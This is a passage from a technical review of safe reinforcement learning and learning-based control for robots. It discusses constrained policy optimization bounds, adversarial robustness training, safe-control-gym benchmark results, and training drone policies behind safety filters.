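the equation of a spring without friction. The multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which matches the lag that Stooke and colleagues observed in training. Real training usually has some damping. They add more by making the multiplier also respond to changes in the cost. With λ̇ = αy + βẏ the equation becomes

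ÿ + βb ẏ + αb y = 0,

and the new middle term acts as friction. A further term responds to the trend of the cost, which completes the PID controller of the title and reduces violations during training.

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods concern the policy at the end of training. According to Stooke and colleagues, these proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. A drone trained in the real world would execute any such policies in flight.

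### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to bound the cost of every intermediate policy. Its algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps and uses existing flights to predict how each change will affect the cost.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_C(x, u), the extra future cost of taking action u once in state x instead of acting as the old policy would. CPO looks for a new policy that

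maximises E[A(x, u)]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(x, u)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

Here A is the corresponding advantage for the reward. The actions come from the new policy, but the states come from flights with the old one. D measures the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities (as a Kullback-Leibler divergence), and the *step size* δ is the upper limit on D. The policies within this limit form the *trust region* around the old policy.

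The new policy will visit somewhat different states from the old one, so the predicted cost is slightly wrong. Achiam and colleagues first bound how far the distribution of visited states can shift when the policy changes by a given amount. From this they derive a limit on the cost after the update:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε/(1 − γ)².

The term ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. This is a real theorem about intermediate policies, which the Lagrangian methods lack. But the numbers are discouraging. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is

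0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001 ≈ 1,400.

If ε is 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by 14. A robot that breaks a limit on every step forever has a discounted cost of 100, so with a budget of 0.5 the bound rules out no policy once ε is above 0.071. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the factor about 5,600.

A smaller step size would tighten the bound, but keeping the excess below 0.5 with ε = 1 would require a δ of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the policy, so each update would be about 2,800 times shorter. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that penalizes the divergence and provably never exceeds the budget, but they note that its steps would be too small in practice, so they use CPO as a workable approximation.

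The implementation introduces further errors because it replaces the costs with linear approximations and estimates everything from a limited number of flights. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also create a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. With these measures, CPO kept the average cost much closer to its limit in their simulations than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem explains the algorithm's design better than its results.

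*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to long-run average costs, with a similar worst-case bound for each update. Because this type of bound limits an expectation, even a perfect one would allow rare, brief constraint violations.

### Limits on bad flights and single states

One way to catch rare bad flights is to constrain the tail of the cost distribution. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of flights. For the policy with one bad flight in a hundred, the mean cost is 0.5, but the average over the worst 10% of flights is 5, so the same budget applied to CVaR would reject this policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a tail constraint into a trust-region method like CPO. It is named after Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost using only the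 mean and variance. The bound holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but it can be very cautious.

Another way is to constrain the cost of the worst step of a flight. If the agent's state includes the largest cost so far, the increases in that number add up to the maximum at the end, so CMDP methods can treat the maximum as an ordinary sum. Suppose the cost is the height above the ceiling and its expected maximum is at most 1 mm. By Markov's inequality, the probability of exceeding the ceiling by 10 cm at any point in the flight is then at most 1%.

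*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for high-probability limits of this kind. As with CPO, the penalty coefficients recommended by the theory often lead to very small steps, so the implementation uses a trust region instead, with a recovery update and a search for a step that satisfies the estimated constraints.

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, use a smooth approximation of the maximum:

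(1/κ) log[(1/T) Σ exp(κcₖ)],

where cₖ is the cost at step k, T the number of steps and κ a constant. If one step out of 250 has a cost of 1 and the others have none, the average is 0.004. With κ = 50, the smooth maximum is 0.89. It can never fall more than log(T)/κ, or 0.11 in this example, below the true maximum, so a limit on it also limits the worst step.

The method applies the same formula across a batch of flights and trains the policy with a Lagrangian method. The theorem shows that training keeps returning to policies whose cost is at most slightly above the limit. It does not identify these policies, and later ones may exceed the limit again. The proof assumes, among other things, that whenever the cost is near or above the limit, some small change to the policy noticeably lowers it. A low smooth maximum on the sampled flights also does not show how the policy behaves among obstacles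 that were not included in training. The method needs a differentiable simulator, so it gives up one of the usual advantages of reinforcement learning.

Brunke and colleagues describe an older approach that uses Lyapunov functions to turn a limit on expected cost over the whole trajectory into conditions on individual states. Checking these conditions takes less computation than evaluating the full expected cost, but the agent must start with a policy that already meets the limit.

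An expected-cost budget can in principle express a hard constraint. If the cost is never negative and the budget d is zero, the expected cost can only meet the budget if violations have probability zero. This is called an *almost-sure* constraint, and discounting does not weaken it, since every step still has a positive weight. In practice, a zero budget causes a problem for the Lagrangian update, because the measured cost can never be below the budget and so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero may lead to poor rewards.

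### Training against model error

The expectations in these theorems are over the training environment. If the agent trains in a simulator with a 27 g drone, a policy that meets its budget there may exceed it on a 21.6 g drone. The theorems contain no model mismatch w and no set W that a designer could enlarge to include the lighter drone.

*Domain randomisation* trains the agent on many versions of the robot by drawing the mass, friction or other simulator parameters from chosen ranges before each episode. Any standard algorithm can then learn a policy that works well on average over these ranges. Brunke and colleagues explain that the ranges approximate the uncertainty set of a robust controller, but the agent does not optimise for the worst case in that set.

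Suppose the simulator draws the drone's mass uniformly between 21.6 g and 32.4 g, and the trained policy fails only for the lightest 1% of masses. Its failure rate in training is 1%. But a real drone has one mass, and if that mass is 21.65 g, the policy may fail on every flight.

*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL) deliberately searches for difficult cases. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that model errors act like additional forces. For example, a drone that is 20% lighter than its model accelerates as though an extra force, equal to a quarter of its own thrust, were pushing the modelled drone upwards. They therefore train a second agent, the *adversary*, to apply disturbance forces. The adversary's reward is the negative of the first agent's, so the training is a zero-sum game. The algorithm repeatedly alternates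 between the two agents, updating one while holding the other fixed.

The designer has to choose how strong the adversary can be. An upward force of 0.066 N represents the light drone's error at hover thrust, but at full thrust the error is twice as large. An adversary whose upward force can exceed the drone's weight of 0.265 N can push the drone through the ceiling under any policy. Pinto and colleagues report that very strong adversaries make learning unstable.

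This game resembles Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in form, but it produces only a policy that did well against the adversaries it faced in training, without a guaranteed safe set. A stronger adversary might still exist. The two agents also compete over reward, and the standard reward in safe-control-gym has no term for constraints, so an adversary would learn to worsen tracking and would have no particular incentive to push the robot over a limit.

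RAP, which the benchmark also includes, trains the agent against a population of adversaries. According to Brunke and colleagues, this makes the agent harder for new adversaries to exploit. It does not show that the agent can withstand every permitted disturbance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing that RARL may fail to converge even for linear systems with quadratic costs, and notes that RARL does not explicitly account for the risk of catastrophic events. RAP and RARL can make a policy more robust, but neither they nor domain randomisation guarantees that it will respect a constraint.

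### The case for learning under constraints

The guarantees are weak partly because Lagrangian methods and CPO apply to problems that the stronger methods cannot handle. They need only a robot or simulator that returns a reward and a cost, and they can handle many state variables. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 102 state variables, far too many for grid-based reachability analysis. For many such robots, a designer could not write down a terminal set either.

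A budget is also better than a fixed penalty. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that designers cannot calculate the right penalty weight from a safety requirement before training. In one of their tasks with a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high constraint costs, and a weight of 5 produced an agent that never learned to earn any reward. With a constraint, the designer states the requirement and the algorithm searches for the weight. The designer can still choose the wrong cost function, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints may only move this problem elsewhere. They reply that people can teach an agent cost functions as well as rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting a human applies to many tasks.

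For some requirements, such as limiting wear on a robot's components, which Stooke and colleagues mention, the average is the right quantity to constrain. No single motor command wears out a bearing, and a limit on each command could be too strict in an emergency and too loose over a year of normal use. A limit on long-run wear lets the agent accept more wear when it matters.

Learning from whole trajectories also lets the agent anticipate some violations that the safety layer would miss. A drone at 0.9 m rising at 2 m/s has no constraint cost yet, but even with its rotors off it will spend about 15 steps above a virtual ceiling. After enough training, the agent's estimate of future cost should be high in this state, and the policy should learn to brake earlier. Some methods use such an estimate, called a *safety critic*, to reject dangerous actions in flight. Brunke and colleagues still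 place these methods at the soft level because the critic is learned from data and can be wrong.

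## Simulation: the first comparison in safe-control-gym

Until 2021, researchers rarely tested these methods under the same conditions. Brunke and colleagues classified the experiments in the work they reviewed and found that researchers who learn a robot's dynamics mostly used abstract numerical examples, while those who encourage safety in RL used physics simulators and grid worlds. Work on certifying learned controllers had the largest share of experiments on real robots, but most of its experiments were still simulated. Only a minority of the research had public code. Brunke and colleagues therefore ran one method of each kind on the benchmark's robots, and Yuan and colleagues followed with a broader set of experiments.

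### Control performance

Yuan and colleagues first compared how well five controllers performed their task. One LQR controller had the true physical parameters. A second LQR and GP-MPC started from parameters that were 50% too large, and PPO and SAC had no model.

All five balanced the cart-pole and followed a sine-shaped reference with the planar quadrotor. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC returned to the target along nearly the same path as the LQR with the true parameters, so its Gaussian process had learned most of the correction it needed.

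The LQR with the wrong parameters also succeeded. An LQR corrects the measured state error at every step, so it tolerates a poor model. The task was therefore not a hard test of model error, and the same 50% error harmed results much more when the task included constraints.

PPO and SAC also balanced the pole, but along very different paths. Yuan and colleagues think this is probably because the agents had a different objective. On the cart-pole, the agents received a fixed reward for every step the pole stayed up, whereas LQR and GP-MPC minimised the quadratic cost. A cart that balances its pole half a metre from the target receives the full reward but keeps adding to the quadratic cost. On the quadrotor, both agents' horizontal speed and pitch oscillated slowly. GP-MPC avoided this because it plans over the upcoming part of the reference, while the agents observe only a target position.

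### Data efficiency

The second experiment measured how much simulated experience GP-MPC, PPO and SAC needed to reach a given score on the same evaluation cost. GP-MPC was ahead before it had collected any data, and the RL agents needed between 400 and 1,000 seconds to match it. GP-MPC reached its best performance with roughly a tenth of that data.

An untrained GP-MPC is essentially ordinary MPC with an uncorrected model. The 400 to 1,000 seconds therefore measure how much practice time the equations of motion saved, not how much the Gaussian process helped. Only GP-MPC's improvement during training comes from learning.

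The costs of PPO and SAC fluctuated strongly during training, which is common in deep RL. Once converged, both could perform about as well as GP-MPC. Yuan and colleagues conclude that learning-based control is "orders of magnitude" more data-efficient than model-free RL, but add that this is largely because it starts from a reasonable model.

### Constraint violations

For the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues plotted the share of time spent violating constraints against the amount of training data. GP-MPC and a CBF filter with a neural-network correction reached low violation rates with far fewer examples than PPO with a safety layer. After training, all three had similar rates.

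Plain PPO also violated the constraints less often with more training, although it was not trained to respect them. A policy that has learned to stay near its target seldom reaches the limits. PPO still violated the constraints more often than GP-MPC or the CBF filter.

The quadrotor test was harder because the reference trajectory left the permitted region, so no controller could follow it exactly without breaking a constraint. GP-MPC stayed within the limits and tracked the reference as closely as they allowed, unlike a linear MPC with overestimated parameters. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it also failed to track the reference.

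The proofs may explain why the safety layer did well on the cart-pole and badly on the quadrotor. The cart-pole task keeps the robot away from its limits, so the layer rarely has to do much. The quadrotor task repeatedly pushes the robot against its limits, and the layer reacts too late, as it did with the vertical drone under the ceiling.

Brunke and colleagues compared a linear MPC with GP-MPC on a planar quadrotor that had to reach a hover point without crossing a diagonal boundary. Both controllers started with a model that had 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia. The linear MPC used this model unchanged, while GP-MPC corrected it using 800 randomly chosen measurements, equivalent to 80 seconds of data.

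The linear MPC crossed the boundary almost immediately. Its model overestimated the drone's mass, so it predicted a shallow path at full thrust while the real drone shot upwards. For example, the 27 g drone from the ceiling example accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s² at its full thrust of 0.53 N, but a model with 1.5 times the mass predicts only 3.3 m/s². That model also predicts that the drone would hover at 0.40 N, which is the thrust the bad policy uses when it hits the ceiling.

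GP-MPC stayed within the boundary and kept a margin proportional to the 95% confidence interval of its predictions. This is the cleanest comparison in either paper, because both controllers had the same wrong model and constraints, so the difference in results must come from the learned correction and the margin.

The second experiment tested the safety layer on a cart-pole with limits on the cart's position. It compared plain PPO, PPO with a penalty for coming close to a limit, and PPO with the safety layer, each trained with ten random seeds. Every agent trained for more than nine hours of simulated time.

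Both constraint-aware agents ended with the same task performance and far fewer violations than plain PPO. The safety layer had fewer violations than the penalty and did not slow learning, but it needed careful tuning, especially of the slack that determines how early it reacts to a limit. The simulation ended each episode at the first violation, so the experiment does not show whether an agent could recover after crossing a limit.

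These nine hours are about 400 times the 80 seconds of GP-MPC data, but the two experiments used different robots and different constraints, and the agents may have trained for longer than they needed. The data-efficiency curves of Yuan and colleagues are better evidence.

The last experiment applied a predictive safety filter to a deliberately mediocre PPO policy. The filter was based on Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear, tube-based method. It kept the cart-pole within the limits on the pole's angle and angular velocity, which the policy violated on its own.

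The filter changed the policy's commands early in the manoeuvre. It was most active near the constraint boundary and near the edge of the set of states from which it could still correct the system, as the theory of control-invariant sets predicts. Brunke and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which is fair because the experiment compares individual trajectories. They did not raise the model error to the point where the filter failed, so the experiment does not show how much error the filter can tolerate.

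### Robustness

Yuan and colleagues also tested RL policies for the cart-pole with different pole lengths and with random noise added to the force. PPO trained on randomised pole lengths had a lower cost than ordinary PPO in both cases, so the randomisation also helped against noise that was absent from training.

RAP performed well with noise on the force but not with a wrong pole length. Its adversaries had disturbed only the input. Pinto and colleagues' idea that model errors act like additional forces does not help much here, because a different pole length changes the acceleration of both the pole and the cart, and a single force on the cart generally cannot reproduce both changes.

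The test did not include LQR or GP-MPC, so it does not show whether a controller that uses equations of motion would have handled either change better.

### Unequal conditions

Yuan and colleagues write that they did not focus on tuning each method and do not claim that one approach is superior. Readers may still be tempted to rank the methods by these results, but the methods had access to quite different information.

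| Method | Equations of motion | Constraints | Reference during tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | yes | none | yes |
| GP-MPC | yes, with wrong parameters | formulas | upcoming section |
| CBF filter with learned correction | yes | formulas | depends on the policy |
| PPO, SAC | no | none | target position |
| PPO with safety layer | no | measured values | target position |

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied how much such differences matter by comparing PPO with a *geometric controller*, a classical design that uses the equations of motion to compute the acceleration a quadrotor needs and then the tilt that produces it. In earlier comparisons, researchers had often trained the RL policy on the exact task but tuned the classical controller by hand, sometimes only for hovering. The classical controller also often lacked information about the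 upcoming trajectory.

When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, the same training tasks and the next ten points of the reference, most of the reported advantage of RL disappeared. Over 1,000 simulated flights, the average position error was 0.12 m for RL and 0.16 m for the geometric controller. RL recovered faster from a large initial error, but the geometric controller had a smaller error after settling.

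In safe-control-gym, the control-theoretic controllers had more information about the reference trajectory than the RL agents did. Kunapuli and colleagues found that upcoming reference points improved both types of controller when tracking a moving target. The oscillations of PPO and SAC may therefore come partly from what the agents could observe, so they are weak evidence that model-free RL tracks trajectories badly.

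The choice of task also affects the comparison. Kunapuli and colleagues had a simulated quadrotor with a rigid arm catch thrown balls. With about two seconds to reach the ball, RL caught 99% and the geometric controller 97%. With 1.09 seconds, RL caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. Balancing a pole and following a smooth sine wave would not reveal such a difference, so the finding that trained agents can match GP-MPC should be read as a result about those two tasks.

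### The value of the supplied model

The data-efficiency result depends most on the model given to GP-MPC. Its parameters were off by 50%, but its equations had the right form, so the Gaussian process did not have to learn that thrust acts along the drone's axis or that a pole falls faster the further it leans.

Still, learning dynamics can take little data even without a good initial model. In *Is Data All That Matters?*, Römer, Brunke and colleagues (2024) assumed no prior knowledge of a planar quadrotor's dynamics and fitted a Gaussian process to between 200 and 600 measurements. Their controller then brought the simulated drone to a fixed point. But they drew the measurements evenly from a wide range of states, including speeds of 5 m/s and tilts of 90°. A real drone that has not yet learned to fly could not collect such data safely. Even so, the result suggests that some of GP-MPC's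 data efficiency comes from learning a model, and would remain if the supplied equations were worse.

The control rate also affects comparisons of how much data two methods need. When Römer and colleagues raised it from 18 to 24 Hz, their controller reached the same cost with 400 measurements instead of 800, because more frequent feedback corrects errors that a better model would have avoided.

Yuan and colleagues give only one rate for their data-efficiency curves, about 10 Hz, rather than one for each method. If the rates differed, the size of GP-MPC's advantage would also depend on whether data is counted in seconds or measurements. For example, if an agent ran at 50 Hz and GP-MPC at 10 Hz, a tenfold difference in seconds would be a fiftyfold difference in measurements. A modest difference in rates would not change the conclusion that GP-MPC needs much less data when it starts with a usable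 model, but "orders of magnitude" is too precise a summary.

The value of this advantage depends on where the data come from. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policies for 200 million time steps, at least three weeks of simulated flight, in about half an hour on one graphics card. A few hundred extra seconds of data hardly matter at that speed, but they do matter on a real drone or when no simulator is accurate enough to train in.

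### Robustness to other kinds of model error

How well learned policies perform compared with classical controllers depends on which part of the model is wrong. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the mass, inertia and thrust of their simulated quadrotor over a range of 20%. The average reward of PPO trained without this variation fell from 14.2 to 13.3 out of 15. The classical geometric controller lost more, falling from 13.4 to 12.0.

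They then trained the RL policy and tuned the geometric controller in a simulation without motor delays or thrust limits, and tested both controllers with the delays and limits added. The RL policy's reward fell to 2.9, with an average position error of 0.86 m, while the geometric controller still scored 12.7. When the policy was trained with realistic motors, its reward recovered to 13.1.

So neither controller was more robust in both tests. The benefit of training with randomised parameters is more consistent. Yuan and colleagues found it by comparing two versions of PPO, and Kunapuli and colleagues also found a small improvement. Neither result is much evidence about errors that the designer did not think to randomise, and the missing motor delays show how much harm such errors can do.

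### Conclusions about constraints

The most reliable constraint results also come from comparing versions of the same method, because these comparisons don't depend on whether RL and control methods competed on equal terms. Adding a safety layer to PPO reduced violations over ten random seeds, and adding a Gaussian process to MPC prevented the violation that the uncorrected model caused.

The difference between GP-MPC and the safety layer is harder to interpret. The safety layer needed more data partly because it had to learn how actions affect the constraints, while GP-MPC was given the constraint formulas and the equations. Limited tuning could also have hurt the safety layer in particular, because it is sensitive to the slack. But increasing the slack would not have given it a multi-step model. Its failure on the quadrotor is consistent with the weakness in its theory, so better tuning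 might have reduced the violations but would probably not have removed their cause.

The comparison provides the least evidence about constrained reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues describe three safe or robust RL methods: the safety layer, RARL and RAP. None of them solves a constrained Markov decision process, and the comparison does not include CPO or Lagrangian methods. The project documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied in 2025 did not list them among the controllers either.

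This omission matters because readers can easily mistake PPO with a safety layer for a representative of safe RL as a whole. A Lagrangian agent could have learned to slow down well before a limit, but it might also have needed even more data than PPO or exceeded its budget throughout training. The 2021 experiments did not test these possibilities, and only later comparisons included such agents alongside provably safe methods.

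## A theorem and experiments on training a policy behind a filter

In the 2021 experiments, Brunke and colleagues added a predictive safety filter to an already trained PPO policy. PPO had optimised the policy for a robot that carries out every command unchanged, but the filter changes some commands. This mismatch could reduce performance, and training with the filter in place from the start might recover some of the loss.

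Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this in safe-control-gym with a simulated 3D quadrotor that flies a figure-eight in five seconds. The state has 12 numbers, and the policy sets the thrust of each of the four rotors 50 times a second. The constraints limit speed, tilt and rate of rotation, and confine the quadrotor to a region 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so no safe policy can follow the reference exactly. Each step earns a reward of exp(−2d²), where d is the distance to the reference in metres. Following the reference exactly for all 250 steps would give a *return*, or total reward, of 250.

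### Three changes to training

The first change is to filter the actions during training, so that the drone carries out only the filter's output. PPO learns from records of states, actions, rewards and next states. The recorded action has to be the one the policy proposed, even though the reward and next state result from the corrected action. The filter then becomes part of the environment. Some other algorithms can learn from actions they did not choose, so they could store the corrected action instead and treat the filter as an expert.

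The researchers also penalised corrections. They subtracted

α‖u_π − u‖²

from the reward at each step, where u_π is the proposed action, u the filtered one and α a weight. A penalty for breaking a constraint comes only after the drone has broken it, and a fixed penalty is the same for a small mistake as for a large one. The correction penalty comes earlier, and it grows with the distance between the proposal and the nearest action the filter accepts.

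Finally, they started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan, so that no episode began with a violation already unavoidable.

They trained each variant with five random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states. For comparison, they also trained PPO without the filter, in some cases with a fixed penalty β for each step that violated a constraint.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
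|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| PPO, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

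Adding the filter after training lowers plain PPO's return by about 22 points, or 10%. Training with all three changes recovers 14 of those points, but a well-chosen violation penalty recovers 10 without any filter during training. The three changes give a return of 214.1, against 210.3 with the penalty. This difference is less than 2%, while the standard deviation over seeds and starting states is about 14 points for both. The advantage may still be real, because some of that spread comes from the starting states, which were the same for all controllers. However, it is too small to justify the extra work on its own.

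The difference in violations during training is much larger. Plain PPO broke a constraint on 82.8% of its training steps, and the best violation penalty only lowered this to 67.0%. With the three changes, the figure was 0.22%, or about one step in every nine seconds of flight. Because some violations remained, the guarantee during training was not a hard one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute these violations to their softening of the filter's constraints. In the test flights with the filter, no controller broke a constraint.

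They also trained every combination of the three changes. Filtering the actions brought violations close to zero, especially when combined with safe starting states, which also made learning faster. Penalising corrections raised the return and made the commands smoother. With α = 1, the commands changed less than half as abruptly as with plain PPO, by the study's measure, although the strongest violation penalty produced even smoother flight.

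Each training step took about five times as long with the filter because the solver had to compute a plan. Agents with filtered actions and safe starts passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than plain PPO, but still needed about twice as much computing time to get there. This makes the filter a poor choice in a fast simulator, though it could be worthwhile on a real drone.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO, which limits the expected cost of each new policy, and the one-step safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, but neither converged on this task. They suspect the cause was the number of state variables and the difficulty of staying safe. The reference itself leaves the permitted region, so tracking it more closely means more violations, which may have made the problem worse. The experiment therefore shows that constrained reinforcement learning was hard to get working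 here, but not how a working version would have compared.

### Dependence on the filter

The two policies with the highest returns behind the filter performed very poorly without it. Their returns fell from 212.6 to 11.2 and from 214.1 to 31.2.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe an effect they call *action aliasing*, which can explain this. It occurs when a filter maps many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the ceiling example, the filter based on the stopping rule allows at most 0.29 N at the 26th step. Proposals of 0.30 N and 0.53 N both become 0.29 N and lead to the same next state, so the reward doesn't favor the smaller one. If the agent still proposes 0.53 N after the filter is removed, the drone receives the full 0.53 N.

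A correction penalty removes the tie. The penalty is 576 times larger for a proposal of 0.53 N than for one of 0.30 N, and zero for 0.29 N. With a large enough weight, the agent learns to propose actions that need little correction, and with α = 10 the average return was the same with and without the filter. But the standard deviation was 50 without the filter and 14 with it, so some unfiltered flights must have gone badly wrong. All the policies broke constraints without the filter, including those trained with the largest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter.

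In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a policy that could work without its filter. They argue that noisy state estimates and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on a humanoid robot. In their simplest test, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
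| Task reward only | not tested | 51.4% |
| CBF filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward | not tested | 91.9% |
| CBF filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. Adding a safety reward, which includes a penalty for corrections, largely solved the problem. But the safety reward alone worked almost as well, so the filter added little to what the policy learned about avoiding obstacles. The filter contributed more when the robot's motion was noisy. In that case, policies run without a filter succeeded 91.7% of the time if trained with both the filter and the safety reward, and 87.6% if trained with the safety reward alone.

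A success rate of 92.7% still means 73 failures in 1,000 attempts, compared with 10 with the filter. Yun and colleagues saw a more extreme drop with a simulated quadrotor, whose safety rate fell from 100% to zero when they removed the safety layer it had trained with. Training can make a policy less dependent on its filter, but the safety guarantee holds only while the filter is in use.

### The trained policies on a Crazyflie

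Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their policies on a real Crazyflie 2.0. The drone had to fly a horizontal figure-eight twice in 15 seconds and stay within 0.95 m of the centre in each direction. The policy set the desired roll and pitch 25 times a second, so the highest possible return was 375. The researchers flew each controller five times.

The policy trained with all three changes and α = 1 had an average return of 316.1. Plain PPO behind the same filter reached 263.5, and PPO with a violation penalty of 1 reached 311.7. The improvement over plain PPO was 20%, much more than in the first experiment, but the improvement over PPO with a well-chosen penalty was again below 2%. The researchers suggest that the filter for the real drone was more cautious and therefore changed the drone's behaviour more, which would hurt a policy that had never trained with it.

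All training took place in simulation, with randomised parameters and added noise. The policy with α = 1 broke a constraint on 6.3% of its training steps, compared with 47.7% for plain PPO and 14.3% with the violation penalty. At 25 Hz, 6.3% is more than one violation per second, which is a concern for training directly on a drone. The filter made each training step only about 14% slower. The simulator now also ran the drone's internal software, which took up most of the time.

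### A perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that an ideal filter does not reduce the performance a safe policy can reach. They define failure as a set of states the robot must never enter and require a probability of exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest control-invariant set that contains no failure states. An action is safe in state x if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A filter φ is *perfect* if, for every state in Ω*,

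- φ(x, u) is a safe action for every proposal u, and
- φ(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

The theorem compares two ways of finding a policy. One is to search only among policies that never choose an unsafe action. The other is to train with any standard algorithm in an environment where the robot carries out the filtered action φ(x, u) instead of the policy's action u, and to keep the filter when the robot is in use. The best achievable return is the same in both cases. If training stops within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the return of the policy and filter together is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

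The proof uses the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value V(x) of a state as the highest expected return from there. In the filtered environment it is

V(x) = max over all u of { R(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the state that follows when the robot carries out φ(x, u). For safe policies in the original environment it is

V(x) = max over safe u of { R(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] }.

The first condition on φ ensures that φ(x, u) is always a safe action, and the second ensures that every safe action equals φ(x, u) for some u. The two equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of actions. Because the discount factor γ is less than 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so V is the same in both cases.

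In the ceiling example, the agent can propose any thrust from zero to 0.53 N at the 26th step, but the drone receives only thrusts from zero to 0.29 N. The designer could have restricted the agent to that range from the start, and the same thrusts would have been available to the drone.

The definition does not require the filter to make the smallest possible change, so a filter that switched off the rotors at every unsafe proposal would also be perfect. A policy trained with that filter could learn to propose 0.29 N and would lose nothing, whereas one trained without it would keep proposing more and have its thrust cut to zero each time. The theorem therefore applies only to policies trained with the filter, not to those that have one added afterwards.

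The result also assumes that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot, the reward and the filter don't change over time. An algorithm that provably converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, as long as it still explores enough. But PPO and similar algorithms with large neural networks usually have no such proof. Although the theorem shows that the best policy behind the filter is worth looking for, an algorithm may still fail to find it.

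Two of the three changes in the 2024 study, filtered actions and safe starting states, create the situation the theorem describes. The third, the correction penalty, is not needed for this. With a perfect filter, the penalty also does not lower the best achievable return, because the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and never be penalized.

In practice the penalty can help or hurt. Some algorithms improve the policy with a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward of each action. Markgraf and colleagues show that action aliasing makes an accurate critic flat in the direction that leads back to the safe actions, so the algorithm has no gradient to follow in that direction. In their tests, penalties clearly improved A2C, which varies its actions at random, on a pendulum and a balancing quadrotor, but made it slightly worse on a navigation task. The shortest safe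 route in that task passes close to obstacles, and an agent that varies its actions at random near the edge of the safe set keeps incurring penalties for corrections. This could also explain why the return in the 2024 study fell to 202.4 with α = 100.

One alternative is to make the filter part of the policy and compute how each correction changes with the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this has the same optimal value as a filter in the environment. For A2C, the learning steps are also identical. For TD3, whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state, several runs with the built-in filter failed to converge. Adding loss terms fixed this, and the results then matched or exceeded those of the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

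### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the walls. They trained SAC behind two filters and compared it with plain SAC and CPO, with five seeds per method. For plain SAC, episodes ended at the first violation, which indirectly penalized unsafe behavior.

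The car has more than 40 observation variables, far too many to compute Ω* exactly. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that avoids collisions and a *safety value function* that estimates whether the fallback will succeed. The value-based filter relies on this estimate. Like a backup CBF, the rollout-based filter simulates the fallback, here for up to 100 steps after the proposed action. It allows the action only if the simulated car stops without a collision.

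The agent with the rollout-based filter had no violations in either task with any of the five seeds. The agent with the value-based filter had some, because the filter's network made errors, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as plain SAC's. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached the highest return, probably learning faster because an unfiltered agent driving fast inside a walled square wastes much of its training on crashes. CPO needed far more steps and eventually caught up on the goal task, but its return on the circle task stayed below that of the agent with the rollout-based filter.

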